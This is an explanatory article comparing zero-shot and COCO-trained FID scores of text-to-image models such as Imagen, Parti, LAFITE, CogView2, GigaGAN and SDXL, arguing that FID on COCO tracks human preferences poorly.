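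| Captions | Imagen chosen as more photorealistic | Caption match, Imagen | Caption match, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 39.5% | 91.4 | 91.9 |
| Without people | 43.9% | 92.1 | 92.2 |

A preference of 50% would mean that raters couldn't tell the difference or didn't care about it. The rise from 39.5% to 43.9% suggests that Imagen was weaker at drawing people. The paper's margin of error for the 39.5% is 0.75 points. That is about what 73 ratings for each of 200 images would give if the captions were fixed, so a different draw of 200 captions could move the result further.

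Imagen's images matched their captions about as well as COCO's photographs did. The captions are short and describe ordinary scenes, so a model that draws the right objects in a plausible setting gets almost everything right. A better model could raise Imagen's score of 91.4 by only a point or so before it scored higher than the photographs.

### The text encoder that COCO could not judge

Saharia and colleagues trained two small diffusion models that differed only in their text encoder, T5-XXL or CLIP's. On COCO, the models had about the same FID and about the same CLIP score, an automatic measure of how well an image matches its caption.

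The Imagen team then wrote DrawBench, a set of 200 harder prompts in 11 categories, such as counting, unusual spelling and objects in unlikely relations ("A horse riding an astronaut"). The small models did badly on these prompts, so the team trained two larger models with 1 billion parameters each. Raters compared sets of eight images from each model and preferred the T5-XXL model's images for caption match in all 11 categories.

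On COCO, replacing the smallest T5 text encoder with the largest improved FID and CLIP score more than enlarging the diffusion model from 300 million to 2 billion parameters did. But once an encoder was good enough for everyday captions, further gains in language understanding no longer improved the score. The COCO and DrawBench tests also used models of different sizes, which could explain part of the contrast between their results.

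Raters also compared Imagen with two OpenAI models on DrawBench. They preferred Imagen to the public version of DALL-E 2 on image quality in all 11 categories and on caption match in 7. They preferred it to GLIDE on image quality in 10 categories and on caption match in 8. Imagen also ranks ahead of both models on FID.

### Parti: an autoregressive model catches up

Parti has almost the same design as the much weaker DALL-E, including a transformer that predicts a 32×32 grid of image tokens one at a time. Its score suggests that diffusion, which GLIDE, DALL-E 2 and Imagen all use, may not have been responsible for the progress.

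Yu and colleagues made several changes to this recipe:

- **Separate encoder and decoder.** DALL-E used one network for text and image tokens. In Parti, an encoder processes the caption and a decoder produces the image tokens, as in machine translation. In early tests at 350 to 750 million parameters, this beat the single-network design.
- **A sharper tokenizer.** DALL-E's tokenizer blurred fine detail. Parti's trained with an additional GAN-style loss, which rewards realistic texture. Once the transformer had finished training, the team also trained a much larger network, with about 600 million parameters, to turn the same tokens back into pixels.
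- **Guidance.** Parti applies classifier-free guidance to its token predictions, with a weight of 1.2 in the FID test.
- **More data.** Parti trained on LAION-400M, FIT400M and JFT-4B, a Google dataset of about 4 billion labelled images, with machine-written captions for some of them.

For each caption, Parti generates 16 images, and CoCa, a network that scores how well images match text, picks the best. DALL-E had used 512 candidates. Before publication, the Imagen team shared its near-complete results with the Parti team, which credits it with showing how important guidance was, so the two scores near 7 are not fully independent.

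The team trained Parti at four sizes. The last column shows how much FID fell per doubling of the parameter count since the previous row.

| Parameters | Zero-shot FID | Fall per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 14.10 | |
| 750 million | 10.71 | 3.1 |
| 3 billion | 8.10 | 1.3 |
| 20 billion | 7.23 | 0.3 |

Even the smallest version of Parti scored about 13 points better than DALL-E, which had 12 billion parameters. Most of that difference must come from guidance, data and the tokenizer, since DALL-E was the larger model.

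The last step, from 3 billion to 20 billion parameters, lowered FID by only 0.87. On PartiPrompts, the team's own set of more than 1,600 prompts, raters preferred the larger model's images in 56.8% of comparisons for realism and 62.7% for caption match. For "a blue Porsche 356 parked in front of a yellow brick wall", only the largest model drew the right car. The 3-billion version drew a clean image of a car that did not match any real model. COCO's captions rarely require such knowledge, so having it improves a model's COCO score by almost nothing.

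Parti's lead of 0.04 over Imagen is not meaningful, because it is less than half the sampling error of about 0.1 and the two papers used different protocols. Yu and colleagues compared Parti's images with 30,000 real ones and cropped the photographs as OpenAI had done for DALL-E, while Imagen's reference was the full validation set. Each Parti image was also the best of 16 attempts, while Imagen made only one attempt per image. Google released neither model with its paper, so outsiders could not rescore them with the same code. Later papers such as *X&Fuse* (2023) copied the published figures into their tables.

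Human raters strongly preferred zero-shot Parti to XMC-GAN, although XMC-GAN's FID of 9.33 is only 2.1 points worse. Yu and colleagues compared the two models on 1,000 COCO captions, with five raters per caption. Parti won the majority vote for 91.7% of the captions on realism and 90.5% on caption match. When it lost on realism, it had usually drawn a cartoon or an illustration.

On the longer captions for COCO photographs, XMC-GAN, which had trained on them, had a better FID than zero-shot Parti, 14.12 against 15.97. Yu and colleagues judged Parti's images much better in both realism and caption match, and called the result a "cautionary tale" about relying only on FID.

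### What a search engine scores

Yu and colleagues also tested a baseline that retrieves existing images instead of generating new ones. For each COCO caption, it returns the image that fits best, according to a network trained to match images with text. In one test it retrieved images from Parti's training data, which corresponds to a zero-shot test, and in another from COCO's training photographs.

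| Images | FID |
|---|---|
| Random photographs from COCO's training set | 2.47 |
| Parti, fine-tuned on COCO | 3.22 |
| Best match from COCO's training set | 6.82 |
| Parti, zero-shot | 7.23 |
| Best match from Parti's training data | 17.97 |

The random photographs have the best FID in the table, although they have nothing to do with the captions. Yu and colleagues measured caption match separately on 5,000 COCO images. A captioning model described each image, and CIDEr, a measure of text overlap, compared the description with the original caption. Random photographs scored 4.8, Parti 83.9, the search baseline 84.1 and the correct photographs 108.3.

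Photographs retrieved by searching COCO's own collection scored 6.82, more than 4 points worse than photographs picked from it at random. Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to repetition. The search may return the same photograph for similar captions, such as "a man surfing" and "a surfer riding a wave". It found only 17,782 different photographs for 30,000 captions, so the retrieved set had less variety than COCO. The search may also favour photographs with one obvious subject, which would shift the average away from COCO's cluttered scenes, but Yu and colleagues don't test this.

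The 17.97 is more revealing because most of the images scored were real pictures from a pool of about 4 billion. That pool is roughly 50,000 times larger than COCO's training set, so repetition should be rarer, yet the score is 11 points worse. The kind of picture probably explains most of the gap, since the web's best match for a plain caption is more likely to be a tidy stock photograph than a snapshot. Picking the single best match also acts like very strong guidance, because it selects the most typical picture for each caption.

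In a vote on 1,000 COCO captions, people judged the retrieved image more realistic than Parti's for 54.8% of the captions, but judged Parti's the better match to the caption for 55.2%. The retrieved images were real, yet their FID was almost 11 points worse than Parti's 7.23. Parti's score therefore suggests that it had learned to generate images like fairly ordinary photographs from plain captions.

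### Fine-tuning to 3.22

Yu and colleagues then fine-tuned Parti on COCO's training set, which lowered its FID from 7.23 to 3.22. The previous best for a COCO-trained model was Make-A-Scene's 7.55. COCO-trained models therefore regained the overall record about a month after losing it.

A fall of this size does not necessarily mean better images. When Ding and colleagues fine-tuned CogView2, an autoregressive model, on COCO, its FID fell from 24.0 to 17.5 in 7,500 training steps, but human raters judged the images worse. The images had taken on COCO's style and followed the captions less accurately. *Re-Imagen* (2022), which describes a model that looks up similar images before it generates one, also reports that the model's images had COCO's style when it could look up COCO photographs. Without those photographs, its images were still of high quality but looked less like COCO. All of Parti's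 human comparisons used the zero-shot model, so it is unknown whether people would prefer the fine-tuned one.

### How much room was left

Parti's zero-shot score was about 4.8 points above 2.47, the lower of the two scores for real COCO photographs. StackGAN's 74.05 was about 71.6 points above it, so Parti had closed about 93% of the gap. The higher score for real photographs, 6.09, is implausible as the lowest achievable score under Parti's protocol, because fine-tuned Parti scored 3.22 and a generator should not match the validation photographs better than fresh photographs from the same collection do. The lowest achievable score for Imagen is less certain, because its evaluation used the full validation set, as did the test that gave 6.09.

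Even the 4.8 points overstate how far FID could fall through better images alone. Fine-tuning on COCO removed 4.0 of them, about 84%, and at least part of that gain must have come from copying the look of COCO's photographs. A zero-shot model that only became better at drawing might have lowered its FID by just a fraction of a point.

FID's feature extractor, the Inception network, is another limitation. According to *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026), Stein and colleagues found in 2023 that Inception features align poorly with human judgements of modern generators, and recommended using features from DINOv2, a newer vision network, instead.

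The models still had many faults in 2022. Yu and colleagues report that Parti could reliably draw up to seven objects of one kind but rarely ten, usually placed objects at random when a prompt specified left or right, and drew bananas when asked for a plate without them. On PartiPrompts, raters preferred Parti to the search baseline 63.2% of the time for realism and 75.9% for caption match, because many of those prompts describe scenes that no existing picture shows. COCO's captions describe existing photographs, so they don't test most of these abilities.

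## Models scored both with and without COCO training

A few groups scored the same model design twice, once with COCO's training set included in its data and once without. These pairs are the closest thing to a controlled test of how much the zero-shot protocol changes FID. The version with COCO data scored better in every pair, by 4 to almost 19 points, though much of that spread comes from differences other than the protocol.

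### LAFITE: a GAN that can train without captions

LAFITE, which Zhou and colleagues posted in November 2021, can learn to draw from captions using photographs that have none. It relies on CLIP, which gives a photograph and a matching caption similar vectors. For each training photograph x, LAFITE takes the image vector f(x), adds noise, and uses the result in place of the missing caption's vector:

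h′ = f(x) + ξ · ‖f(x)‖ · ε / ‖ε‖

Here ε is Gaussian noise and ξ sets its strength. LAFITE then rescales h′ to length 1. A caption's vector lies near the photograph's vector but not exactly on it, so the noise trains the generator to handle nearby vectors too. In CLIP's 512 dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to f(x), so the cosine similarity between h′ and f(x) is about 1/√(1 + ξ²), or 0.89 at ξ = 0.5.

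If a training photograph shows a red bus, the generator learns to turn vectors near that photograph's vector into pictures of red buses. At test time, CLIP converts the caption "a red bus on a city street" into a vector that should be close to the photograph's, so the generator draws a red bus although it has never trained on a caption.

The generator is adapted from StyleGAN2, a GAN originally built to produce images without text, and it receives the vector at every layer. Where captions exist, LAFITE can use their real vectors instead of h′, so Zhou and colleagues could train it on several combinations of data.

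| Training data | FID on COCO |
|---|---|
| 3.3 million captioned web images (zero-shot) | 26.94 |
| COCO photographs without captions | 18.04 |
| Captioned web images, then COCO photographs without captions | 17.44 |
| COCO photographs with captions | 8.12 |

The web images come from Conceptual Captions (CC3M). The only change from the first row to the third is added training on COCO's photographs, without captions. This lowered the model's FID by 9.5 points, half of the 18.8-point gap between the zero-shot and fully COCO-trained scores. The 17.44 comes from a variant in which a small network learns what noise to add. With the simple noise in the formula, fine-tuning reached 20.89, which closes about a third of the gap.

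Zhou and colleagues needed about four days to reach an FID of 18 when training from scratch, but only three hours when fine-tuning the pretrained model. Three hours is probably too short for the model to learn much about drawing new kinds of object, so most of the improvement likely came from adopting the look of COCO's photographs.

### Why LAFITE's gap is too large

The 18.8-point gap also reflects how little data the zero-shot LAFITE had. CC3M has about 40 times as many images as COCO's training set, but only about 1% as many as the 250 million pairs used to train DALL-E. A zero-shot model needs far more images than a COCO-trained one because it has to learn about kitchens, buses and baseball games from whatever its web data happens to contain, while COCO's 80,000 training photographs show the same kinds of scene as the test.

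*GALIP* (2023) helps to separate the two effects. It introduced a later GAN that builds CLIP into both the generator and the discriminator, and reported COCO FID scores for versions trained separately on three datasets. The score was 5.85 after training on COCO, 16.12 after CC3M and 12.54 after CC12M, which has 12 million pairs. Quadrupling the web data closed about a third of the 10.3-point gap under the same protocol. Two web datasets are too few to tell how far more data would continue to narrow the gap.

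The COCO-trained LAFITE also benefited from web data, because CLIP was trained on 400 million image-text pairs. When Zhou and colleagues replaced CLIP with RoBERTa, a network trained only on text, the COCO-trained FID rose to 29.55. Using CLIP's text network without its image network gave 16.21, and using both gave 8.62. The headline score of 8.12 came from a stronger version of CLIP, while the zero-shot model probably used the standard one, so the like-for-like comparison is probably 26.94 without COCO training and 8.62 with it.

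### Make-A-Scene: a layout before the picture

Make-A-Scene, Meta's autoregressive model from March 2022, generates a rough layout before it generates the image. The layout is a segmentation map that labels each pixel with a category. Gafni and colleagues used 133 categories for objects and backgrounds, 20 for parts of people and 5 for parts of faces, plus a map of the edges between neighbouring regions. A tokenizer compresses the layout into 256 "scene tokens", each with 1,024 possible values.

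The transformer reads up to 256 text tokens, predicts the 256 scene tokens, and then predicts 1,024 image tokens. For "a dog running on a beach", the scene tokens might mark the areas of sky, sea and sand and the outline of a dog, and the image tokens fill in the colours and textures. A user can also supply a sketch as the layout. No training loss forces the image to follow the layout, so the image can differ from it.

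Adding scene tokens worsened FID from 18.01 to 19.16, although raters found the images with scene tokens more photorealistic in 65.3% of comparisons. FID later improved to 7.55 with guidance and a tokenizer that reproduces faces more accurately. Gafni and colleagues also gave the finished model the layouts as input, which produced an FID of 4.69. If those layouts came from the COCO photographs themselves, as seems likely, the model received information about the images it was scored against, and the 4.69 belongs in neither series.

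### "Filtered" in the Make-A-Scene table

Make-A-Scene scored 7.55 with COCO's training set in its training data and 11.84 without it. Gafni and colleagues label the second score "filtered" in their table, which is equivalent to zero-shot.

In OpenAI's DALL-E 2 paper, Ramesh and colleagues use nearly the same label, "filt", for scores computed after removing the COCO validation photographs that resemble training images. Gafni and colleagues mean something different, since they list GLIDE at 12.24, its score before this removal.

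The DALL-E 2 table misplaces Make-A-Scene's 11.84 in the "filt" column, beside 12.89 for GLIDE and 10.87 for DALL-E 2. The textbook *Multimodal Deep Learning* (Akkus, Djakovic and colleagues, 2023) repeats the error. The score should be compared with GLIDE's 12.24 and DALL-E 2's 10.39, so Make-A-Scene's lead over GLIDE was 0.4 points, not 1.05.

The other filtered scores in Gafni and colleagues' table are 26.94 for LAFITE, 34.60 for their re-creation of DALL-E, 32.20 for CogView and 36.53 for its 512-pixel version.

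COCO material may still have influenced the FID of 11.84, either through the tokenizers, which were trained on COCO, or through the training images from YFCC100M, a photo archive that overlaps with COCO. The paper does not describe a search for duplicates. If either source helped, a strictly zero-shot score would be slightly worse and the gap slightly wider.

COCO made up only about 1% of the training data. Its 82,000 training photographs have five captions each, which adds about 410,000 pairs to the main dataset's 35 million. It is surprising that such a small addition could lower FID by 4.3 points. One explanation is that COCO's captions are easy to recognise, since they are short, plain descriptions in a uniform style. A transformer could learn that this style goes with casual snapshots, and every test caption is written in it. Gafni and colleagues don't test this or state how often COCO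 examples came up during training. Yu and colleagues list the 7.55 as a fine-tuned score, but the Make-A-Scene paper mentions no separate fine-tuning stage on COCO.

### CogView2: a better FID and worse images

CogView2, the 6-billion-parameter successor to CogView, appeared in April 2022. It generates a 20×20 grid of image tokens, then enlarges it to 60×60. Ding and colleagues trained it on about 30 million text-image pairs before fine-tuning it on COCO. Fine-tuning lowered its FID from 24.0 to 17.5, and the first 2,500 steps alone brought it to 19.2.

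They also computed FID after blurring the images, which hides fine texture.

| Model | No blur | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Radius 4 | Radius 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogView2, zero-shot | 24.0 | 19.7 | 16.8 | 17.2 | 17.2 |
| CogView2, fine-tuned on COCO | 17.5 | 13.4 | 10.9 | 10.6 | 10.4 |
| Gain | 6.5 | 6.3 | 5.9 | 6.6 | 6.8 |

The gain is about the same at every blur radius, so fine-tuning seems to have changed the broad content of the pictures more than their texture. One difference is the number of objects in a picture. Ding and colleagues note that many images in their web data show a single object, whereas COCO's photographs show objects in context. For "a cup of coffee", the zero-shot model might draw one cup on a clean background, and the fine-tuned model might add a table with plates and a person's arm.

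In the human evaluation, however, the fine-tuned version of CogView2 did worse than the original, even though the captions came from COCO, the dataset used for fine-tuning. Ding and colleagues drew 50 captions and had 92 people rate images from six sources, including both versions. The raters scored clarity, texture and relevance to the caption, gave an overall score, and picked the best image for each caption. Ding and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned version had learned COCO's busy scenes while the raters preferred isolated subjects.

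The 6.5-point drop in FID therefore reflected a closer resemblance to COCO's photographs, with no visible improvement in quality. Fifty captions is a small sample, and a gentler fine-tuning run might have done less harm. But if a model's FID can improve by 6.5 points while its images get worse, an equal difference between a COCO-trained model and a zero-shot one is weak evidence about which makes better images.

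### The pairs side by side

*ERNIE-ViLG* (2021) also reports zero-shot and fine-tuned scores, for Baidu's 10-billion-parameter autoregressive model trained on 145 million Chinese image-text pairs. The zero-shot score uses the best of 60 images per caption, and the fine-tuned score uses the best of 10. The gap would probably be wider with equal numbers of candidates.

| Model | Data for the zero-shot version | How the other version used COCO | Zero-shot FID | COCO-trained FID | Difference | Ratio |
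|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAFITE | 3.3 million pairs | Trained on it alone | 26.94 | 8.12 | 18.8 | 3.3 |
| GALIP | 3 million pairs | Trained on it alone | 16.12 | 5.85 | 10.3 | 2.8 |
| GALIP | 12 million pairs | Trained on it alone | 12.54 | 5.85 | 6.7 | 2.1 |
| Parti | More than 4 billion images | Fine-tuned | 7.23 | 3.22 | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| ERNIE-ViLG | 145 million pairs | Fine-tuned | 14.7 | 7.9 | 6.8 | 1.9 |
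| Make-A-Scene | 35 million pairs | Included in training | 11.84 | 7.55 | 4.3 | 1.6 |
| CogView2 | 30 million pairs | Fine-tuned | 24.0 | 17.5 | 6.5 | 1.4 |

No single correction factor fits these pairs. Dividing DALL-E's zero-shot score of about 27.5 by CogView2's ratio gives about 20, close to DF-GAN's score, while dividing it by LAFITE's ratio gives about 8, better than XMC-GAN's. Dividing Imagen's 7.27 by LAFITE's ratio gives 2.2, better than the 2.47 that Gafni and colleagues measured for real photographs.

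The ratio varies even for a single model. CogView2's was 1.25 after 2,500 steps of training on COCO and 1.37 after 7,500. Each developer chose when to stop, so the COCO-trained score depends partly on how long that training lasted.

The difference between a model's zero-shot and COCO-trained scores is more consistent than the ratio. Leaving out the two rows with only about 3 million web pairs, the difference is between 4.0 and 6.8 points, although the zero-shot scores range from 7 to 24. A rough allowance of 4 to 7 points therefore seems reasonable for a zero-shot model with a score above 10 and plenty of training data. By that allowance, GLIDE fine-tuned on COCO would have scored between 5 and 8, better than XMC-GAN's 9.33. The allowance fails for the best models, because subtracting 7 points from Imagen's score leaves almost nothing. It could be drawn on a chart as a range around the zero-shot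 points, but it could not be used to merge the two series into one.

### What counts against zero-shot models

The pairs consistently show that zero-shot models score worse because their pictures don't look like COCO's. The clearest evidence comes from *Re-Imagen*, which looks up two similar images before drawing, so the source of those images can change while the model's weights stay the same. It scored 5.25 when it searched COCO's training set and 6.88 when it searched LAION, a collection of 400 million web images. A smaller version scored 5.73 and 7.32. On a second test set, drawn from Wikimedia images, searching that set's own training images gave 5.88 and LAION gave 5.80. Access to matching images clearly helped only on COCO, where, according to *Re-Imagen*, they mainly supply the style.

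The choice of web training data can also change FID. *Shifted Diffusion for Text-to-image Generation* (2022) describes Corgi, a model that, like DALL-E 2, first turns a caption into a CLIP image vector and then generates an image from it. Its developers trained the first part on 900 million image-caption pairs and, separately, on a subset of 15 million. The smaller set gave a slightly better FID, 10.60 against 10.88, although they judged the images from the larger set to be better and to match their captions more closely. They suspect that the smaller set contains many images similar to COCO's.

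Training can also make a model's images less like COCO's. *CoRe* (2026) fine-tuned its image models on synthetic pictures, and their COCO FID rose to between 28 and 33.

### What counts in their favour

Zero-shot models usually have far more training data, which makes them better at drawing. This improvement is real, and it biases the comparison only if a reader attributes the whole gain to better methods. Some COCO-trained models also benefited from large datasets. The fine-tuned Parti had billions of images, and LAFITE's 8.12 depends on CLIP's 400 million pairs.

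Leaked test images are a more obvious worry. *ImageReward* (2023), which introduced an automatic score based on human preferences, objects to both protocols. It argues that fine-tuned FID doesn't reflect how most people use the models, and that zero-shot FID may be unfair because some models' pretraining data could have included COCO images. The first objection is sound, but the second matters little for OpenAI's models, whose scores barely changed without the overlapping photographs.

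Sampling choices can affect FID more than COCO training does. Guidance alone lowered Make-A-Scene's FID by 6.9 points, while COCO training lowered it by 4.3. Re-Imagen tested five guidance weights for the base model and four for the super-resolution model, and reported the combination with the best FID. This advantage cancels out in most comparisons between versions of a model with and without COCO training, because both can use guidance, but it remains when a chart compares a guided zero-shot model with a GAN from 2019.

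Picking the best of several images per caption, as was done for DALL-E, Parti and CogView2, has a similar effect. CoRe's comparison excludes such scores because its developers consider them not comparable with single-image scores.

A well-trained zero-shot model scores roughly 4 to 7 points worse because its images resemble COCO less than a COCO-trained model's do. COCO photographs leaked into its training data improve the score by less than one point. Guidance can improve it by more than the whole penalty, but people also prefer guided images, so much of that gain reflects better images. Overall, the zero-shot scores probably understate how much the images had improved since the COCO-trained GANs.

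The comparison of XMC-GAN with Parti supports this. FID fell by 6.1 points from XMC-GAN to fine-tuned Parti, but by only 2.1 points to zero-shot Parti. Yet raters in Yu and colleagues' study overwhelmingly preferred the zero-shot images to XMC-GAN's.

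## Zero-shot COCO scores after Parti, 2022–2026

Zero-shot FID on COCO barely improved after Parti scored 7.23 in June 2022. Among prominent later models that generate from the caption alone, the lowest scores were 6.95 in November 2022 and 6.66 in 2023, the latter about 0.6 points better than Parti's. The best zero-shot score had fallen by 5 points in the six months before Parti. People's preferences show that image generators kept improving after 2022, so the small change in FID probably reflects a limit of the metric more than a slowdown in progress.

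| Model | Date | Family | Parameters | Zero-shot FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parti | June 2022 | Autoregressive | 20 billion | 7.23 |
| Stable Diffusion | 2022 | Diffusion | 0.9 billion | 8.59 or 9.62 |
| eDiff-I | November 2022 | Diffusion | 9.1 billion, with text encoders | 6.95 |
| Muse | January 2023 | Masked tokens | 3 billion | 7.88 |
| StyleGAN-T | January 2023 | GAN | 1 billion | 13.90 |
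| GigaGAN | March 2023 | GAN | 1 billion | 9.09 |
| DeepFloyd IF | 2023 | Diffusion | 4.3 billion | 6.66 |
| UNIFIED | November 2026 | Diffusion | 0.55 billion | 18.74 |

### Small gains at the top

*eDiff-I* (2022) describes an Nvidia model that uses different networks at different noise levels, whereas most diffusion models use the same one throughout. The caption matters most at high noise levels, where the network settles the main content of the picture, while the last, low-noise steps determine how sharp the picture is. The developers trained one shared network on all noise levels and then trained copies of it on narrower ranges.

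Adding specialists lowered FID slightly. The version without specialists scored 7.35. Two specialists in the network that enlarges images to 256 pixels brought it to 7.26, two in the base model to 7.11, and a third there to 6.95. The paper's table gives 6.95 for this last version, but its text gives 7.04. Either way, the lead over Parti is 0.3 points or less, which is too small to rank models scored by different groups.

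eDiff-I also reads captions with both T5 and CLIP, the text encoders that the Imagen team had compared. On COCO, either encoder alone gave about the same result. On Visual Genome, a dataset whose captions average 62 words against COCO's 11, T5 did better. COCO's short captions again hid a difference in language understanding.

The survey *Text to Image Generation and Editing* (2025) reports an FID of 6.66 for the largest version of DeepFloyd IF, an open model that closely follows Imagen's design.

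Models that retrieve existing images before generating a new one scored lower still. Re-Imagen reached an FID of 5.25 when it could search COCO's training set. Meta's CM3Leon, an autoregressive model that also uses retrieval, reported 4.88 in 2023. These scores don't belong in the same series, because these models receive real pictures as well as the caption.

Re-Imagen also shows that COCO can miss most of an improvement. Its zero-shot FID was only 0.4 points better than Imagen's, but when raters judged pictures of specific landmarks, they found 82% of Re-Imagen's faithful to the prompt and the landmark's appearance, against 27% of Imagen's. Re-Imagen had the advantage of reference pictures of each landmark, but COCO scores barely reflect this ability because the captions rarely name a specific landmark. Raters found both models equally photorealistic.

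Scores for COCO-trained models have not improved either. *Text-to-Image GAN with Pretrained Representations* (2025) reports 5.48 for its COCO-trained GAN, TIGER, and calls this a new state of the art, although fine-tuned Parti had scored 3.22 in 2022. TIGER's zero-shot score was 11.96.

### GigaGAN: a GAN with web-scale data

By 2022, diffusion and autoregressive models had all the best zero-shot FID scores, while LAFITE, the best-known zero-shot GAN, scored 26.94. LAFITE was trained on so few image-text pairs that its score didn't show whether GANs were worse or had just been trained on less data. Kang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling up GANs for Text-to-Image Synthesis*, trained a GAN called GigaGAN on two web collections with billions of pairs in total.

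Kang and colleagues added captions to StyleGAN2, but making it larger didn't work. They measured FID on 10,000 images at 64×64 pixels, so their scores are not comparable with FID-30K.

| Version | Parameters | FID |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 with captions | 28 million | 29.91 |
| The same, enlarged | 159 million | 34.07 |
| Redesigned | 164 million | 13.67 |
| Redesigned, enlarged and trained for longer | 653 million | 9.18 |

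The redesign added attention layers, filters that change with the caption, and a penalty for images paired with the wrong caption. It also added a loss that rewards images CLIP can match to their captions, which alone lowered FID by 4.3 points. The model in the last row has four times the parameters and was trained for more than thirteen times as many steps with a larger batch, so the separate effects of size and training are unknown.

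GigaGAN has 1 billion parameters, including a second network that enlarges its images. Its zero-shot FID-30K was 9.09, better than DALL-E 2's 10.39 from a year earlier. It makes a 512-pixel image in 0.13 seconds because a GAN needs only one pass through the network.

GigaGAN's score suggests that model family matters less for FID than the records of 2021 and 2022 imply. GigaGAN (a GAN), Stable Diffusion (a diffusion model) and the 3-billion-parameter version of Parti (an autoregressive model) all scored between 8 and 10. Kang and colleagues list Google's Muse (2023) slightly lower, at 7.88. Muse is a fourth kind of model, which learns to predict hidden image tokens from the visible ones and the caption.

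More data doesn't guarantee a better score, however. StyleGAN-T, another GAN with about 1 billion parameters, scored 13.90 after training on 250 million pairs, while GALIP had scored 12.54 with 12 million. GigaGAN took about 4,800 GPU-days to train and StyleGAN-T about 1,800, so computing power may explain part of the gap between their scores.

Kang and colleagues concede that GigaGAN's images are "not necessarily better" than those of models with a higher FID. They show prompts for which DALL-E 2's images are more realistic and follow the text more closely, and suggest that FID on COCO may be misleading in this case. GigaGAN's single-digit score is therefore good evidence that a GAN can learn from web-scale data, but weak evidence that GigaGAN had caught up with DALL-E 2.

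Whether GigaGAN beats Stable Diffusion depends on which Stable Diffusion score is used. GigaGAN is ahead of the 9.62 that Kang and colleagues measured for version 1.5, but behind the 8.59 listed in the eDiff-I table. Re-Imagen's table gives Stable Diffusion 12.63, but that is the score of the earlier latent diffusion model on which Stable Diffusion was based.

### The ranking changes at 64 pixels

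StyleGAN-T's developers computed or collected scores at two image sizes. At 64×64 pixels, their GAN beat every diffusion model in the comparison.

| Model | FID at 64 pixels | FID at 256 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN-T | 7.30 | 13.90 |
| GLIDE | 7.40 | 12.24 |
| Latent diffusion | 7.59 | 12.63 |
| eDiff-I | 7.60 | 6.95 |
| Stable Diffusion | 8.40 | 8.59 |
| LAFITE | 14.80 | 26.94 |

*StyleGAN-T* (2023) attributes the weak result at 256 pixels to the layers that enlarge the image. The same may apply to GLIDE, since eDiff-I's lead of more than 5 points over it disappears at 64 pixels, so most of that lead seems to come from fine detail. The comparison is rough because some models produce 64-pixel images directly, while others produce larger images that the developers shrank. Still, five of the six models are within 1.1 points of each other at 64 pixels, which suggests that by late 2022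 they were about equally good at matching COCO's overall content.

### SDXL: better images, worse FID

Stability AI's SDXL has about three times as many parameters in its main network as its predecessors, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1. In *SDXL*, Podell, English and colleagues (2023) asked users to pick their favourite from images generated by four models.

| Model | Share of votes |
|---|---|
| SDXL with an extra refining step | 48.44% |
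| SDXL | 36.93% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 7.91% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 6.71% |

The two versions of SDXL together received 85% of the votes. Podell and colleagues also computed FID on 10,000 COCO captions, and SDXL scored worst of the three models. Its CLIP score, which measures how well images match their captions, was only slightly better than its predecessors'.

Kirstain and colleagues had found a similar conflict among versions of Stable Diffusion and suspected that the guidance weight caused it. The guidance weight can't be the whole explanation here, because Podell and colleagues compared the models over a range of weights.

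SDXL's size and crop settings are another possible cause. During training, the network receives each picture's original size and crop position. For generation, the developers set the crop position to zero, which centres the subject, and a user can request the look of a large, sharp original. These settings make SDXL's pictures attractive but could also make them less like COCO's cluttered snapshots, though Podell and colleagues don't test this.

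### Ratings on COCO's own captions

Otani, Togashi and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation*, compared FID with human ratings of images for COCO captions. For each of 1,000 captions, three workers rated the original photograph and one image from each of four models. They scored each image from 1 to 5 for realism and for how well it matched the caption, for a total of 15,000 annotations.

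| Images | Realism | Caption match | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 3.09 | 4.35 | 32.19 |
| GLIDE (small public version) | 2.56 | 2.96 | 39.80 |
| CogView2 | 2.19 | 3.55 | 29.57 |
| LAFITE | 1.77 | 3.73 | 34.46 |
| Real photographs | 4.49 | 4.78 | |

These FID scores are far above the published FID-30K scores, so only their order is informative. CogView2 had the best FID, but raters ranked it third for realism, and GLIDE had the worst FID but ranked second. The FID order matched the raters' order for three of the six pairs of models, which is no better than chance. Four models are too few to estimate how often FID order differs from raters' judgments in general.

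CLIP scores were no better at measuring how well images matched their captions. LAFITE and Stable Diffusion both scored higher than the real photographs, although raters thought the photographs matched their captions best. LAFITE's training rewards a good CLIP score, which may explain its result.

Human ratings also depend on the protocol. In a pilot with lightly screened workers, Stable Diffusion's average realism was 3.81, and the raters barely agreed. With Amazon's "Masters", workers with a good record on its platform, the average was 2.65 and agreement was much higher. Otani and colleagues also found that with fewer than about 100 captions, the ranking of these four models could change by chance. That makes the 50-caption vote on CogView2's fine-tuning less reliable, but the 85% vote for SDXL is too lopsided for ordinary noise to explain.

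Many researchers were still relying on automatic scores at the time. Of 37 text-to-image papers that Otani and colleagues reviewed, 17 had no human evaluation. None of the other 20 reported how much their raters agreed.

### What researchers report instead

Kirstain and colleagues proposed replacing both the metric and the captions. They collected more than 500,000 choices between pairs of images from people who had written their own prompts, such as one for a giant ice cream cone melting into a river through a city, and trained a model called PickScore to predict the choices. On the COCO images where FID's correlation with human rankings was −0.900, PickScore's was 0.917. The test was fairly easy for PickScore, because two of the three image models in it had also supplied images for its training data.

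Podell and colleagues put their FID results in an appendix. They also had people compare images that SDXL and Midjourney, a commercial image generator, made from Parti's prompts, and SDXL won 54.9% of the 17,153 votes.

Researchers still use FID on COCO mainly in work on smaller models, faster sampling and guidance. *Single-Transformer Latent Diffusion*, from November 2026, introduces UNIFIED, which uses one network to compress images, generate them and turn them back into pixels. The paper reports zero-shot FID-30K scores of 19.34 for the 218-million-parameter version and 18.74 for the 554-million-parameter version in an appendix.

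Its main text uses three tests of how well images follow a prompt. GenEval uses 553 prompts to check for the right objects, numbers, colours and positions. DPG-Bench uses 1,065 long, detailed prompts, and GenAI-Bench uses 1,600 prompts. The recent models that the main text compares with UNIFIED at 512 pixels also have published GenEval scores.

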